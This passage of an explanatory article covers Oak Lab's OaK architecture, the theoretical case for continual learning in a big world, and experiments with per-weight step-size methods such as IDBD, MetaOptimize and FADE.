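- It seems easy, but has to wait for the other processes.
- It seems done.

The second rating belongs to generating features. The other matches between ratings and processes are inferences. The first rating fits learning policies, value functions, options and option models. Record-keeping seems to be the process that has to wait, since there must first be something to keep records about, and "seems done" best fits posing subtasks. Planning is harder to match to a rating.

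This estimate makes OaK sound closer to completion than it is. According to the first rating, much of the architecture depends on something that doesn't exist yet. The estimate also doesn't allow for problems that might appear only when all the processes run together.

Sutton's account was much the same nine months later. At MIT in May 2026, he blamed the lack of large-scale examples mainly on the lack of reliable continual learning, which he said the field had needed for "literally, 40 years". He said conventional deep learning can fail catastrophically, either by forgetting or by losing the ability to learn. The Tech's report of the lecture lists generating new features from existing ones as the other unsolved problem. According to 胡, Sutton said again in Shanghai that July that nobody could build OaK yet, and that human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

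The next table compares OaK's processes with Oak Lab's launch material, its first research post and the Sequoia interview. "Empty" means none of these sources contains specifics about the process.

| OaK process | Main Alberta Plan steps | What Oak Lab has said or published |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the main policy and value function | 1–6 | Research post on separate step sizes; website describes learning without stored or replayed data |
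| Generate features | 2, 3 | Interview: propose new random units and test them |
| Rank features | 1, 2, 8 | Empty |
| Pose subtasks | 10 | Empty |
| Learn options | 10 | Empty |
| Learn option models | 10 | Interview: agents should learn their own models, with abstractions they discover; no method given |
| Plan | 7–10 | A stated goal on the website and in the interview; no method given |
| Keep records | 11 | Empty |

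The research post introduces NetworkIDBD, a method for learning a separate step size for every weight in a neural network. Any of OaK's learning processes could use such a method, so the post applies to more than the first row. The method might also help with ranking, because a feature with a large learned step size is probably relevant. The founders have said the least about subtasks, options and record-keeping, which are the parts that most distinguish OaK from other agents that learn a model. This is consistent with following the Alberta Plan in order, but it also means that the lab's early results will provide little evidence of whether those parts work.

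### What connects the company to OaK

The company's name strongly suggests that it plans to build OaK. Sutton came closest to an explicit commitment when Sequoia's Alfred Lin asked what would happen if everything went right. "We implement the architecture", he answered, and added that the agent would then learn continually, form abstractions, plan and reason. He didn't name the architecture, but the description matches OaK. Javed tied the company's thinking to the Alberta Plan when he said that the later half of the plan, which includes Oak, addresses where an agent's abstractions come from.

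In *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, a Chinese technology press article written two days after the announcement, 钟 (2026) said that advancing OaK is the company's core direction. This is the journalist's description, not a quotation from either founder. It is probably right, but the announcement, as BetaKit and The Decoder quote it, mentions only reinforcement learning, run-time experience and the need to rework deep learning.

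The link between the first research post and OaK is also an inference, though a safe one, because the post is about the learned step sizes that OaK requires. The abstract that NeurIPS published for Sutton's 2025 talk began its list of needs with agents that learn continually. MIT CSAIL, which hosted the 2026 lecture, published a later version in which Sutton put "Most of all" before the same item. Two months later, he founded Oak Lab, which is starting with continual learning.

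### Worse results first, and a small team

Javed expects the lab's systems to perform worse than existing ones at first, because developers have spent years refining today's methods. In his view, AI research is stuck in a "local minima", where every small change makes things worse even though a better position exists further away. He thinks a new kind of learning algorithm could eventually reach similar performance with much less energy. He argues that the large labs can't take this route because they are "so locked into a product" that they can't accept a period of worse results.

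The Alberta Plan similarly warns that its first complete prototype, at step 8, would be "weak and limited in many ways" because it would have no options.

Javed's claim about the large labs is too strong as a general rule. DeepMind ran Sutton's Edmonton lab for about six years, and the Alberta Plan lists DeepMind Alberta among its affiliations. DeepMind closed the lab a few months after the plan appeared, which fits his claim better. If Oak Lab's first systems do badly, the results will be hard to interpret, because Javed predicts this but it would also happen if the approach were wrong. Small comparisons in which the new and old methods get the same data and computation would be more informative, especially if the new method's advantage held up as the tests grew.

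The plan to stay small follows from the same view. Everyone the company hires "has to come to see what we see", Javed said, and few people do. Sutton wants the team to be "super aligned" so its members can work together productively. A group of perhaps fifteen people who already agree can avoid arguing over the basics, but it may be slower to notice if a shared assumption is wrong.

### Other companies with a similar diagnosis

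Oak Lab has the most in common with Keen Technologies, the company its founders left. The two seem to differ mainly over current deep learning methods. In a post quoted by The Next Web, Sutton wrote that these methods need "a thorough reworking".

David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, has founded Ineffable Intelligence. 钟 describes it as a bet on a similar reinforcement learning approach, while The Next Web calls it a different route. Both could be true, because a company can rely on reinforcement learning as heavily as Oak Lab does without making its agents learn after release. Silver's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but it did so at design time and in games whose rules supplied the model.

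Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees with Sutton that larger language models won't be enough and that agents need a model of the world. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to develop such models. Sutton emphasizes a model of what the agent's own options lead to, which the agent learns and corrects while it acts. He thinks the field must fix continual learning before it can build one.

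## The theoretical argument that an agent must keep learning

Sutton and Javed put continual learning first because of what they call the big world hypothesis. Javed gave a talk about it in 2023, and he and Sutton published it the next year in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*. According to Amii's summary of the talk (2023), in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent couldn't represent the best policy even with infinite data.

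### From a big world to endless learning

Sutton told Sequoia Capital's hosts why this means that an agent has to keep learning. With his reasons included, the argument is:

1. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents.
2. An agent has limited memory and computing power, so it can't store the right value or action for every situation.
3. It therefore has to approximate, and its approximations will be severe.
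4. At any given time, the agent is in one small part of the world, and later it will be in others.
5. An approximation fitted to the part the agent is in works better there than one fitted to the whole world.
6. Conclusion: the agent does best if it keeps adjusting its approximation as it goes, so it should never stop learning.

Suppose the cleaning robot works on two floors. One has a dock in every corridor, so battery charge matters little and its weight should be low. The other has a single distant dock, so the weight should be high. If the robot spends a month on each floor, it can relearn the weight after every move and do better than with any fixed compromise. If it changed floors every ten minutes, it would keep using a weight learned on the previous floor, and a fixed compromise would be safer. The argument for continual learning therefore requires both a big world and experience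 that stays similar for long enough to be worth adapting to.

An engineer could give the robot a feature for the floor number so that it no longer needs to relearn this weight, but Sutton and Javed argue that the world contains far more such differences than an agent has room for. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the world therefore seems ever-changing to the agent, whether or not the world's rules change.

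The 2023 summary limits the claim to "many" problems, whereas Sutton said "any agent" on the podcast. The narrower claim is easier to defend. Tic-tac-toe, for example, is so small that any computer can store the best move for every position and stop learning.

### Why two equally complex agents can't fully model each other

Sutton supports the first premise mainly by noting that the world contains other minds. According to The Tech, he said at MIT that fully modeling other people or agents is intractable because their minds are as complex as one's own.

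If two robots have the same amount of memory, filled with information that neither can compress, a complete description of the second would fill the first robot's memory, leaving no room for the program that uses it or for information about the building. If the second robot also tried to model the first, its model would have to include the first robot's model of the second, and so on without end. To predict what the second robot will do next, the first would have to run the same computations faster than the second does.

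*Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, contains a related argument about a single agent. Because the agent is part of its environment, a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a full copy of the agent. A computer can't contain an exact copy of itself because its memory is finite, although an infinite fractal can.

These arguments rule out complete models, but the cleaning robot doesn't need one. It has to predict whether a visitor will step aside, and it can ignore almost everything else in the visitor's mind. So the comparison of equal minds shows that an agent must approximate, but how crude its approximations are depends on the task.

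### Tracking in a world whose rules never change

*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) shows that an agent can do better by continuing to learn even in a stationary environment, one whose rules never change. The paper compares tracking, in which the agent keeps adjusting to recent experience, with converging on the one answer that is best on average.

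Their simplest example is a ring of colored places. Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, describes a version with ten black places in a row and ten white ones. At each time step the agent either wanders to a neighboring place, without seeing anything, or looks at the color where it is. Before each look it has to give a probability that it will see black. It has a single weight w to work with:

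probability of black = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

After each look, the agent changes the weight by the step size times the error, which is 1 minus the prediction if it saw black and 0 minus the prediction if it saw white.

An agent that converges ends up at w = 0 and predicts 0.5, because half the places are black. An agent with a step size of 4 also starts at w = 0, but its prediction keeps changing. When it first sees black, its error is 0.5, so w rises to 2 and the prediction rises to 0.88. A second look at black raises the prediction to 0.92. If the agent then moves into the white region and looks, w falls to about −1.2 and the prediction drops to 0.23. The agent never learns where it is on the ring, but it is usually right because it is usually still in the region it last saw.

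Koop measured the agents' average loss, where the loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the color it then saw. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

| Chance of looking at each step | Loss after converging | Lowest loss with tracking | Step size that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 4 |
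| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 4 |

An agent would get a loss of 0.10 by giving the correct color a probability of about 90% every time. Tracking's advantage shrinks when the agent looks less often, because it is more likely to have left the region since its last look. With very large step sizes, tracking did worse than converging, because the agent became so sure of one color that it took many looks to change its prediction after crossing into the other region.

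The 2007 paper also tested tracking in Go, on a 5-by-5 board. Both programs judged positions by adding up weights for small patterns of stones. The converging program played 250,000 practice games against itself and then fixed its weights. The tracking program began each game with no knowledge, but before every move it played 10,000 practice games from the current position. The two programs played 200 games for each set of patterns.

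| Largest pattern | Number of features | Games won by tracking | Computing time, tracking | Computing time, converging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 75 | 62.5% | 3.5 minutes | 10.1 minutes |
| 2 × 2 | 1,371 | 80.5% | 5.7 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| 3 × 3 | 178,518 | 86.5% | 9.1 minutes | 22.2 minutes |

A stone in the center is usually good on such a small board, so the converging program gives it a high weight. Koop describes one position in which only a corner move saves Black's stones. The tracking program found that move because it was training for that position alone.

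The Go result is weaker evidence for continual learning than the ring result. The tracking program could look ahead from the actual position using the exact rules of the game, so part of its advantage may come from planning. Koop also reports a later test by Silver against the program GnuGo at its weakest setting. Silver's program won 5% of games with only long-term weights from earlier practice, 18% with only short-term weights learned during the game, and 32% with both. The best version combined training beforehand with learning during play, much as Javed suggests for language models.

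### Formal definitions of never stopping

Since 2023, several researchers have tried to turn these examples into a general theory. They first need to define what it means for an agent to stop learning.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent as any rule that turns its whole history into probabilities for the next action. They choose a set of simpler agents, called a basis. The basis could, for example, contain one agent for every possible setting of a network's weights, and gradient descent would then switch from one of these agents to another. An agent stops learning if, after some history that can occur, it behaves like a single member of the basis from then on. A problem is continual reinforcement learning if none of the best available agents ever stops learning. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) builds on this definition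 and treats the 2023 paper's measure of performance as the special case of a risk-neutral agent.

Abel and colleagues prove that every agent can be described as searching through a basis, and that there are infinitely many bases for which this is true. Their definition provides a criterion for identifying continual learning problems, but doesn't establish that any real task, such as cleaning an office, is one.

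*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) adds the limit on the agent's size. The agent tries to get the highest average reward over an endless life with limited computation. Learning theorists often measure an agent's regret, meaning how much worse it does than an agent that knew everything relevant from the start. In the usual setting, regret per step falls to zero as the agent learns. Kumar and colleagues find that it typically persists here because the agent can't hold enough information. They also find that such limits can make endless adaptation worthwhile even in a stationary environment. In this framework, an agent loses nothing by forgetting information it will never need again.

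*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two requirements for a test environment: adding capacity to the agent should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tries to meet such requirements without artificially limiting the agent. It places the agent inside the environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which simple local rules can carry out any computation. The agent occupies a finite part of an unbounded world, so some behavior is beyond it, however large it is.

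They also give the agent a special goal, interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future, given the past)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, here the agent's own observations and actions. Interactivity is high when the agent's future is complicated but its past makes that future predictable. Nobody can compute K in general, so in practice the agent's score is the difference between two prediction errors, one from a copy of its predictor with frozen weights and one from a predictor that keeps learning.

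For this practical version, Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second result follows almost directly from the goal, because if the predictor stops changing, the two errors are identical and the score is zero. The theorem doesn't cover an agent with a different goal, such as keeping floors clean. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate, but haven't proved, that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behavior with equal or lower interactivity, including behavior that maximizes reward.

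*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) focuses more on how much an agent should adapt. It describes a trade-off between adapting to new tasks and retaining old ones, and the balance depends on how a task's duration compares with a threshold called the critical task duration. This fits the example of the robot on two floors, where whether relearning was worthwhile depended on how long the robot stayed on each floor.

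### Do the weights have to change?

The ring of colored places doesn't show that an agent's weights must change, because an agent with fixed weights and one bit of memory can match or beat the best tracking results. It stores the last color it saw and always predicts that color with the same confidence. Between looks it moves an average net distance of 0.20, 0.58 or 1.33 places, depending on how often it looks. Dividing by ten, the length of a region, gives the chance that the color has changed, which is about 2%, 6% or 13%. If the agent sets its confidence to match, its losses are 0.10, 0.22 and 0.39.

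The example does show that something inside the agent has to change with its experience. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, whether this change counts as learning depends on the choice of basis. If the basis is "always predict black" and "always predict white", each with fixed confidence, the one-bit agent switches between the two forever and so never stops learning. If the basis also includes rules with memory, the agent is itself a member of the basis and counts as having stopped learning from the start. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) sets aside problems such as catastrophic forgetting by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs correctly after every observation. The learner's beliefs keep changing, but its update rule stays fixed.

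Javed accepts that an agent can store part of what it learns in its state, but says it must also be able to update its weights. His example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet. An agent relying on short-term memory would have trouble adapting to such a deep change if nothing in its earlier training had prepared it to use that memory. This is a plausible practical reason to update weights, but the theory doesn't settle how far a large memory, such as a language model's context, and good prior training could replace those updates.

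### What happens when agents get bigger

Lewandowski and colleagues' construction applies to agents of any size, because no agent can become larger than a world that contains it. This matters because larger models have been a major source of progress in AI, and an argument that applied only to small agents would lose its importance as agents grew. Sutton's point about other minds also holds as computers improve, provided everyone's improve at the same rate.

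However, an agent with enough capacity can stop benefiting from tracking on a particular task. Black can always win on a 5 by 5 Go board, and a program that had stored perfect play would gain nothing from tracking. In the 2007 experiment, tracking's advantage grew as both programs got more features. Koop suggests that both came closer to perfect play, so a small edge was enough to win. More capacity therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the benefit of tracking right away, but on a small enough task it eventually will.

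The theory also gives little indication of how large the benefit is. The best possible agent might never stop learning and yet do only slightly better than one that stopped. Learning takes computation that the agent could use to choose its actions, and a bad update can damage what it has already learned. For a large, well-trained agent doing a familiar job, freezing the weights might be better.

### Synthetic data and self-driving cars

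The founders also use the big world hypothesis to argue against synthetic data, which is training data generated by programs. When Sonya Huang asked whether producing it was a general method that improves with more computation, Sutton called it "a big mistake".

Javed objected that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. Huang replied that a developer can measure which dataset improves the model more. Javed then asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big labs went on vacation. If someone wanted a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, experts would first have to work out what data it needed, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could do without them. This argument depends on people doing that work today, and it would be much weaker if software could propose the data, test it and keep what helped.

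Huang also pointed out that developers can create infinitely many synthetic worlds. Sutton answered that a little program makes a small world, which will be wrong about things that matter, such as the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. He is right about those examples, but his phrase "a big mistake" is too sweeping. For Go or formal mathematics, a short program can contain the exact rules, as Sutton acknowledged later in the interview. His own 2007 tracking program learned entirely from simulated games.

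Huang's best counterexample was self-driving cars. She understood that many of the newest companies train their systems mainly in simulation and then adjust them for real roads. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build those simulators. He assumed that they had repeatedly trained the car in simulation, found that it behaved differently on the road, and fixed the simulator by hand. Sutton added that something unexpected would still happen once the car was driving. Neither reply shows that the method fails. Javed's is mostly about cost, which a company with a valuable enough product can pay. Sutton's is a reason for the car to learn after release as well, but it can still be trained in simulation first.

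The founders don't reject simulation itself. Javed said that agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves". Koop's 2008 thesis had similarly suggested that an agent that doesn't know the rules could learn a predictive model and use it to simulate experience for tracking.

Sutton's complaint about small worlds applies equally to a simulator that the agent builds itself, because that simulator has to fit inside the agent. But the agent can adapt it to its current surroundings and correct it quickly. A self-made simulator may also lack rare events. Engineers can include a child running into the road in a simulator from the first day, but a car that relied only on its own experience might not model this until it had happened.

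## Experiments on giving every weight its own step size

Oak Lab's first research post is about the cleaning robot's problem with the flickering light. SGD adjusts the weights of noise along with those of useful signals. According to The Next Web, Sutton and Javed argue that Adam, a standard method for training large networks, has the same fault. To correct it, they offer Sutton's 1992 algorithm for a single layer of weights, IDBD, and their new version of it for neural networks, NetworkIDBD.

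### Why useless inputs slow down the useful ones

When SGD learns from an example, its prediction for that same example moves by

change in prediction = step size × error × (x₁² + x₂² + …)

Suppose there are 20 inputs and the square of each one averages 1. The squares then sum to about 20, so a step size of 0.05 would remove the whole error on an example in one update, including any part due to chance. If only five inputs carry information, a learner that ignored the other 15 could use a step size four times as large with the same effect on the error. With a million inputs and the same five useful ones, a shared step size would have to stay below about a millionth, and the five useful weights would hardly change.

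### The IDBD updates

*Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (Sutton, 1992) introduced IDBD as an improvement on earlier methods by Sutton and Robert Jacobs. IDBD learns from each example as it arrives and has one free parameter, the meta step size θ, which sets how fast the step sizes change.

For each input xᵢ, IDBD stores a weight wᵢ, the logarithm βᵢ of that weight's step size, and a memory trace hᵢ. The learner predicts the target by adding up the weighted inputs, and the error is the target minus the prediction. It then makes these updates, in this order:

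1. Log step size: βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ × error × xᵢ × hᵢ
2. Step size: αᵢ ← e^βᵢ
3. Weight: wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ × error × xᵢ
4. Memory trace: hᵢ ← hᵢ × [1 − αᵢxᵢ²]⁺ + αᵢ × error × xᵢ

The weight update follows the cleaning robot's rule, except that each weight has its own step size αᵢ. The memory trace adds up recent changes to the weight. Each update multiplies the trace by 1 − αᵢxᵢ², so older changes fade. The small plus sign means a negative factor counts as zero.

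The log step size, βᵢ, rises when the present example moves the weight in the same direction as recent ones did, because the steps have been too small. It falls when the directions are opposite, because the weight has been going back and forth. Using the logarithm keeps the step size positive. It also means that a rise of 0.04 in βᵢ increases the step size by about 4%, whether it was 0.1 or 0.00001.

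These rules come from gradient descent on the step sizes. The trace hᵢ estimates how much wᵢ would differ now if βᵢ had been slightly larger all along. The slope of half the squared error with respect to βᵢ is −error × xᵢ × hᵢ, and the first update moves βᵢ down that slope. Differentiating the weight update gives the trace update if we ignore the effect of βᵢ on the other weights. Sutton made this approximation to reduce the computation IDBD needs, and it becomes important in networks with many layers.

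### Two steps by hand

Suppose the target is 2 on both steps. One input is always 1, so it is useful for predicting the target. The other is +1 on the first step and −1 on the second, and is unrelated to the target. The weights and traces start at 0, both step sizes start at 0.1, and the meta step size is 0.1.

| | Useful input | Noise input |
|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** (prediction 0, error 2) | | |
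| Input | 1 | 1 |
| Change in log step size | 0 | 0 |
| Step size | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New weight | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New trace | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Step 2** (prediction 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, error 2) | | |
| Input | 1 | −1 |
| Change in log step size | 0.1 × 2 × 1 × 0.2 = +0.04 | 0.1 × 2 × (−1) × 0.2 = −0.04 |
| Step size | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| New weight | 0.408 | 0.008 |
| New trace | 0.387 | −0.011 |

After step 1, IDBD cannot distinguish the inputs. On step 2, the useful weight increases again while the noise weight has to come back down, and their step sizes begin to separate.

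IDBD has no advantage yet over plain SGD, which would have reached weights of 0.4 and exactly 0. The advantage builds over repeated steps. On a third step, the useful input's log step size would rise by another 0.06, because its trace has grown. If the noise input's log step size fell by 0.04 on every step, its step size would go from 0.1 to 0.001 in about 115 steps. A truly random input would sometimes repeat its sign, and its step size would briefly rise. On average it would still fall, because any weight on a useless input adds to the next error, and that part of the error always moves the weight back toward zero.

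The same example shows why Sutton calls this cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher fits a model to some of the data and tests it on data held back. IDBD tests the weights on each new example before training them on it. Suppose the useful input's step size had been 10% larger on step 1. Its weight would have been 0.22, and the error on step 2 would have been 1.98 instead of 2. A 10% larger step size for the noise input would have made the error 2.02. IDBD therefore raises the useful input's step size and lowers the noise input's. The "online cross-validation" in NeurIPS's abstract of Sutton's OaK talk refers to this kind of test, repeated on every example for as long as the agent runs.

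### Tests in which the best step sizes are known

*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) compared IDBD with SGD, RMSProp and Adam. RMSProp divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Adam does the same and also smooths the gradients over time. Both of Oak Lab's founders worked on the paper, more than two years before they started the company.

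The smallest test had two inputs. The correct weight for one was always 0, and the correct weight for the other was 1 or −1, with an even chance of changing sign every 20 steps. Degris and colleagues ran a million steps with each pair of fixed step sizes and found that the best pair was 0 and about 0.33. IDBD moved steadily toward that pair. RMSProp raised or lowered both step sizes together, and in two of its three runs it ended up further from the best pair than it had started.

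The larger version has 20 inputs. Fifteen have a correct weight of 0, and the other five have weights of 1 or −1, one of which changes sign every 20 steps. For comparison, Degris and colleagues ran a version of SGD with the 15 useless weights fixed at 0 and the best step size for the rest. IDBD did as well as this version without any prior information about which inputs mattered. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than plain SGD.

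Methods like Adam fail here because they divide each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients, which is the same for every weight. A weight's gradient is the error times its input, all the weights share the same error, and the inputs all have the same spread. The division therefore leaves every weight with the same step size. IDBD instead adjusts each weight's step size according to whether its successive gradients tend to have the same sign.

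The last test had only one weight, whose correct value drifted at a speed that changed every 50,000 steps. The target also contained random noise with a variance of 1. If σ is the typical drift per step, the best step size is

α = (−σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²)) / 2

which gives 0.62 for a drift of 1 and 0.91 for a drift of 3. IDBD followed the best value closely. RMSProp moved the wrong way, since faster drift causes larger errors and RMSProp responds to larger errors by taking smaller steps.

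A serious practical weakness of IDBD is that its best meta step size depends on the scale of the targets. When the correct weights in the 20-input test changed from ±0.1 to ±10, the best meta step size shifted by five orders of magnitude, while SGD's best step size stayed the same. In the example above, a target of 20 instead of 2 makes both the error and the trace ten times larger, so the useful input's log step size rises by 4 instead of 0.04. Its step size becomes about 55 times larger, and its weight jumps to 111, although the correct weight is 20. IDBD is meant to spare people from choosing step sizes, but somebody would then need to choose the meta step size very carefully. Degris and colleagues suggested combining IDBD with normalization like Adam's, an approach already tried in 2012 in an algorithm called Autostep.

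### NetworkIDBD and the problem of many layers

In January 2024, Degris and colleagues still considered practical step-size optimization in deep networks an open question. NetworkIDBD is Oak Lab's answer, but press coverage gives few details about it. The Next Web reports that in the founders' tests it learned the real pattern while SGD "drowns in the junk". The article mentions that the post contains numbers but repeats none of them, and it doesn't describe the task, the rule for hidden layers, or how Adam did in the tests. This is enough to say that NetworkIDBD beat SGD on problems its inventors chose, but not by how much or in how large a network.

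The article also says that the algorithm rewards only signals that predict something. IDBD, at least, reduces the step size of a noise input more gradually than this suggests. In the two-step example, the noise input still has a step size of 0.096 after its first correction.

Extending IDBD to hidden layers is difficult because the weights affect one another's gradients. In a single layer, changing a weight by a small amount changes the prediction by that amount times a fixed input. In a network, changing an early weight also changes the features that later layers receive, and with them the gradients of other weights. An exact trace would have to account for all these effects, which make up the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. For a network of 15 million weights, the Hessian has 225 trillion entries. IDBD keeps only the entries that pair a weight with itself. In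 a single layer these are xᵢ², which is why its trace update contains the term αᵢxᵢ².

Researchers have tried several ways around this. Nicol Schraudolph extended IDBD to multilayer networks in 1999, and others later used his version to track human movement in video. In 2024, Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton took another approach for reinforcement learning, learning step sizes only in the last layer, where the output is a weighted sum and IDBD's mathematics still applies. It is unclear from The Next Web's account whether NetworkIDBD resembles either method.

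### MetaOptimize

*MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) tested learned step sizes in much larger networks. Its method chooses step sizes to reduce a discounted sum of future errors, much as a value function adds up future rewards. Future errors aren't available yet, so the method computes how earlier step sizes contributed to each error once it arrives. IDBD is a special case of this approach.

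In practice, they leave out the Hessian. With the Lion optimizer, most of the missing terms would have been zero anyway, because Lion uses only the sign of a gradient, and a tiny change in one weight rarely changes the sign of another weight's gradient.

They also let the log step size change by only about 0.001 per update, regardless of the scale of the gradients, which avoids IDBD's trouble with large targets. A step size can still change more than 20,000-fold in 10,000 updates. They used the same setting in every experiment without tuning it.

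The results were good, with some qualifications:

- On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, an image network called ResNet-18 learned better with MetaOptimize than with the best fixed step size. This was true for all four combinations of methods they reported, even though MetaOptimize started from step sizes 10 to 100 times too small.
- On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, MetaOptimize beat four other automatic methods.
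- On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a language model with 15 million parameters learned better with MetaOptimize than with every alternative except one. The exception was AdamW (Adam with a steady shrinking of the weights) on a carefully tuned schedule of step sizes.

Losing to a tuned schedule matters less for Oak Lab than for a company training a language model. Engineers tune a schedule by repeating the training with different settings and keeping the best one, but an agent that learns from its own life can't repeat the same experience to compare settings.

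The experiments don't support giving each weight its own step size, though. MetaOptimize learned either one step size for the whole network or one for each of several blocks of layers. Using several step sizes brought no consistent gain, and none on ImageNet. Sharifnassab and colleagues expect more fine-grained step sizes to help eventually and suggest that their approximations may have limited the gains.

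The experiments also used fixed datasets, in batches of 100 to 256 examples, rather than a changing stream of data. This affected the method's design. With the default settings, apart from weight decay, the trace adds up every change since training began, so in a changing world an update from a year ago would count as much as today's.

### Learning how quickly to forget

Step sizes control how much each weight takes in from new examples. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, use the mathematics of IDBD to control how much each weight keeps. Their method, FADE, adapts weight decay, which shrinks a weight slightly toward zero at every update:

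wᵢ ← (1 − λᵢ) × wᵢ + α × error × xᵢ

A weight with decay rate λᵢ retains what it has learned for roughly 1/λᵢ steps. Engineers normally choose one rate for the whole network, but FADE learns a separate rate for each weight. It adjusts the rate's logarithm using a trace that estimates how the weight would differ if its decay had been stronger.

They repeated the 20-input test from 2024, with and without random noise in the target. The table gives the average squared error over 200,000 steps. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 5 without noise and 6 with it. With noise, no learner can get below 1.

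| Method | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3.63 | 5.12 |
| SGD with fixed decay | 2.73 | 4.09 |
| FADE | 1.65 | 3.04 |
| IDBD | 1.49 | 2.94 |
| IDBD with fixed decay | 1.30 | 2.72 |
| FADE and IDBD together | 1.25 | 2.65 |

These results support IDBD and come from a team that included neither Sutton nor Javed. IDBD cut SGD's error by more than half when there was no noise. FADE did nearly as well by learning decay rates of about 0.9 for the useless inputs, which erased their weights almost at once, and about 0.02 for the useful ones. A rate of 0.02 means a memory of around 50 steps, which is sensible when each useful weight changes sign about every 100 steps. Adding FADE to IDBD gave only slightly lower error than IDBD with a well-chosen fixed decay.

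Ramesh and colleagues then tested FADE in networks, using it only in the last layer. In one test, a network had to imitate another whose 20 outputs changed at different speeds. FADE with SGD had an error of 0.0073, about half of AdamW's 0.0138. However, SGD with a well-chosen fixed decay in the last layer alone had an error of 0.0099. Much of the improvement therefore came from treating the last layer differently from the hidden layer, and the rest came from the individual rates.

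The pattern was stronger in a test with handwritten characters. The network received one image at a time, and every 2,500 images the experimenters shuffled the labels of all 47 classes, so the network had to learn new labels for the same shapes. Accuracy is the average over 5 million images.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD with fixed decay | 33.5% |
| AdamW | 37.2% |
| SGD with a cap on the size of weights | 61.2% |
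| SGD with fixed decay in the last layer only | 80.1% |
| SGD with FADE in the last layer | 80.7% |
| SGD with FADE in all layers | 53.5% |

In the last layer, learning a separate decay rate for each weight raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points over the best fixed rate. It mainly helped by recovering from bad settings. When the initial decay rate was a hundred times too small, accuracy was 53.1% if the rate stayed fixed and as high as 75.0% if FADE could change it. Separate rates helped a little more when 24 of the classes kept their labels throughout, reaching 84.6% accuracy compared with 83.0% for the best fixed rate.

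When Ramesh and colleagues applied the single-layer rule to the hidden layers without modification, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 53.5% (last row of the table). They conclude that the approximation isn't good enough there. FADE inherits this approximation from IDBD, so a simple extension of IDBD to every layer might have the same problem. The most important thing to learn about NetworkIDBD is whether it avoids this problem.

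FADE and MetaOptimize seem to disagree about whether different parts of a network need different treatment, possibly because MetaOptimize's tasks never changed. In the label-shuffling test, the shapes stayed the same but their names kept changing, so there was good reason to treat the layers differently. If this explanation is right, separate step sizes should be most valuable in the kind of changing world Sutton has in mind, but nobody has yet tested this in a large network.

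### From twenty inputs to a large network

Small synthetic tasks are good for finding out why a method works or fails. Degris and colleagues knew the best step sizes for their tasks, so they could show that RMSProp was moving the step sizes in the wrong direction. This would be almost impossible to establish in a language model with billions of weights. Their tests show convincingly that Adam's normalization doesn't separate useful inputs from useless ones.

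But these tasks suit IDBD unusually well. The inputs are independent, so ignoring the interactions between weights does little harm. All inputs have the same scale, which removes the problem that normalization is meant to solve. The same five inputs remain useful throughout. In a network that is still learning, however, a feature can be useless for a long time and then become important, perhaps because an earlier layer has changed what it represents.

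IDBD would be slow to respond. The tiny step sizes that Sutton described to Sequoia Capital's hosts protect old knowledge, but they also produce tiny traces, and IDBD relies on the trace to raise a step size again. If the useful input from the example above started with a step size of 0.0001 and the error stayed at 2, the step size would need roughly 350 steps to climb back to 0.1. For a robot that learns every ten minutes, that is nearly two and a half days. With an ordinary step size of 0.1, the weight would have reached most of its correct value in about 20 steps.

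The record of attempts to improve on Adam is another reason for caution. A tutorial at ICML 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences, described these attempts as "mostly failed". In a 2020 benchmark, newer methods consistently did no better than Adam. In the self-tuning track of AlgoPerf, a 2024 contest between training methods, only one entry beat AdamW, and it was a version of AdamW with different step sizes. This mildly supports Sutton's view that step sizes are worth the effort. But these comparisons used conventional training, so they are weak evidence about learning from a changing stream, where Adam may be easier to beat.

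### Two extra numbers for every weight

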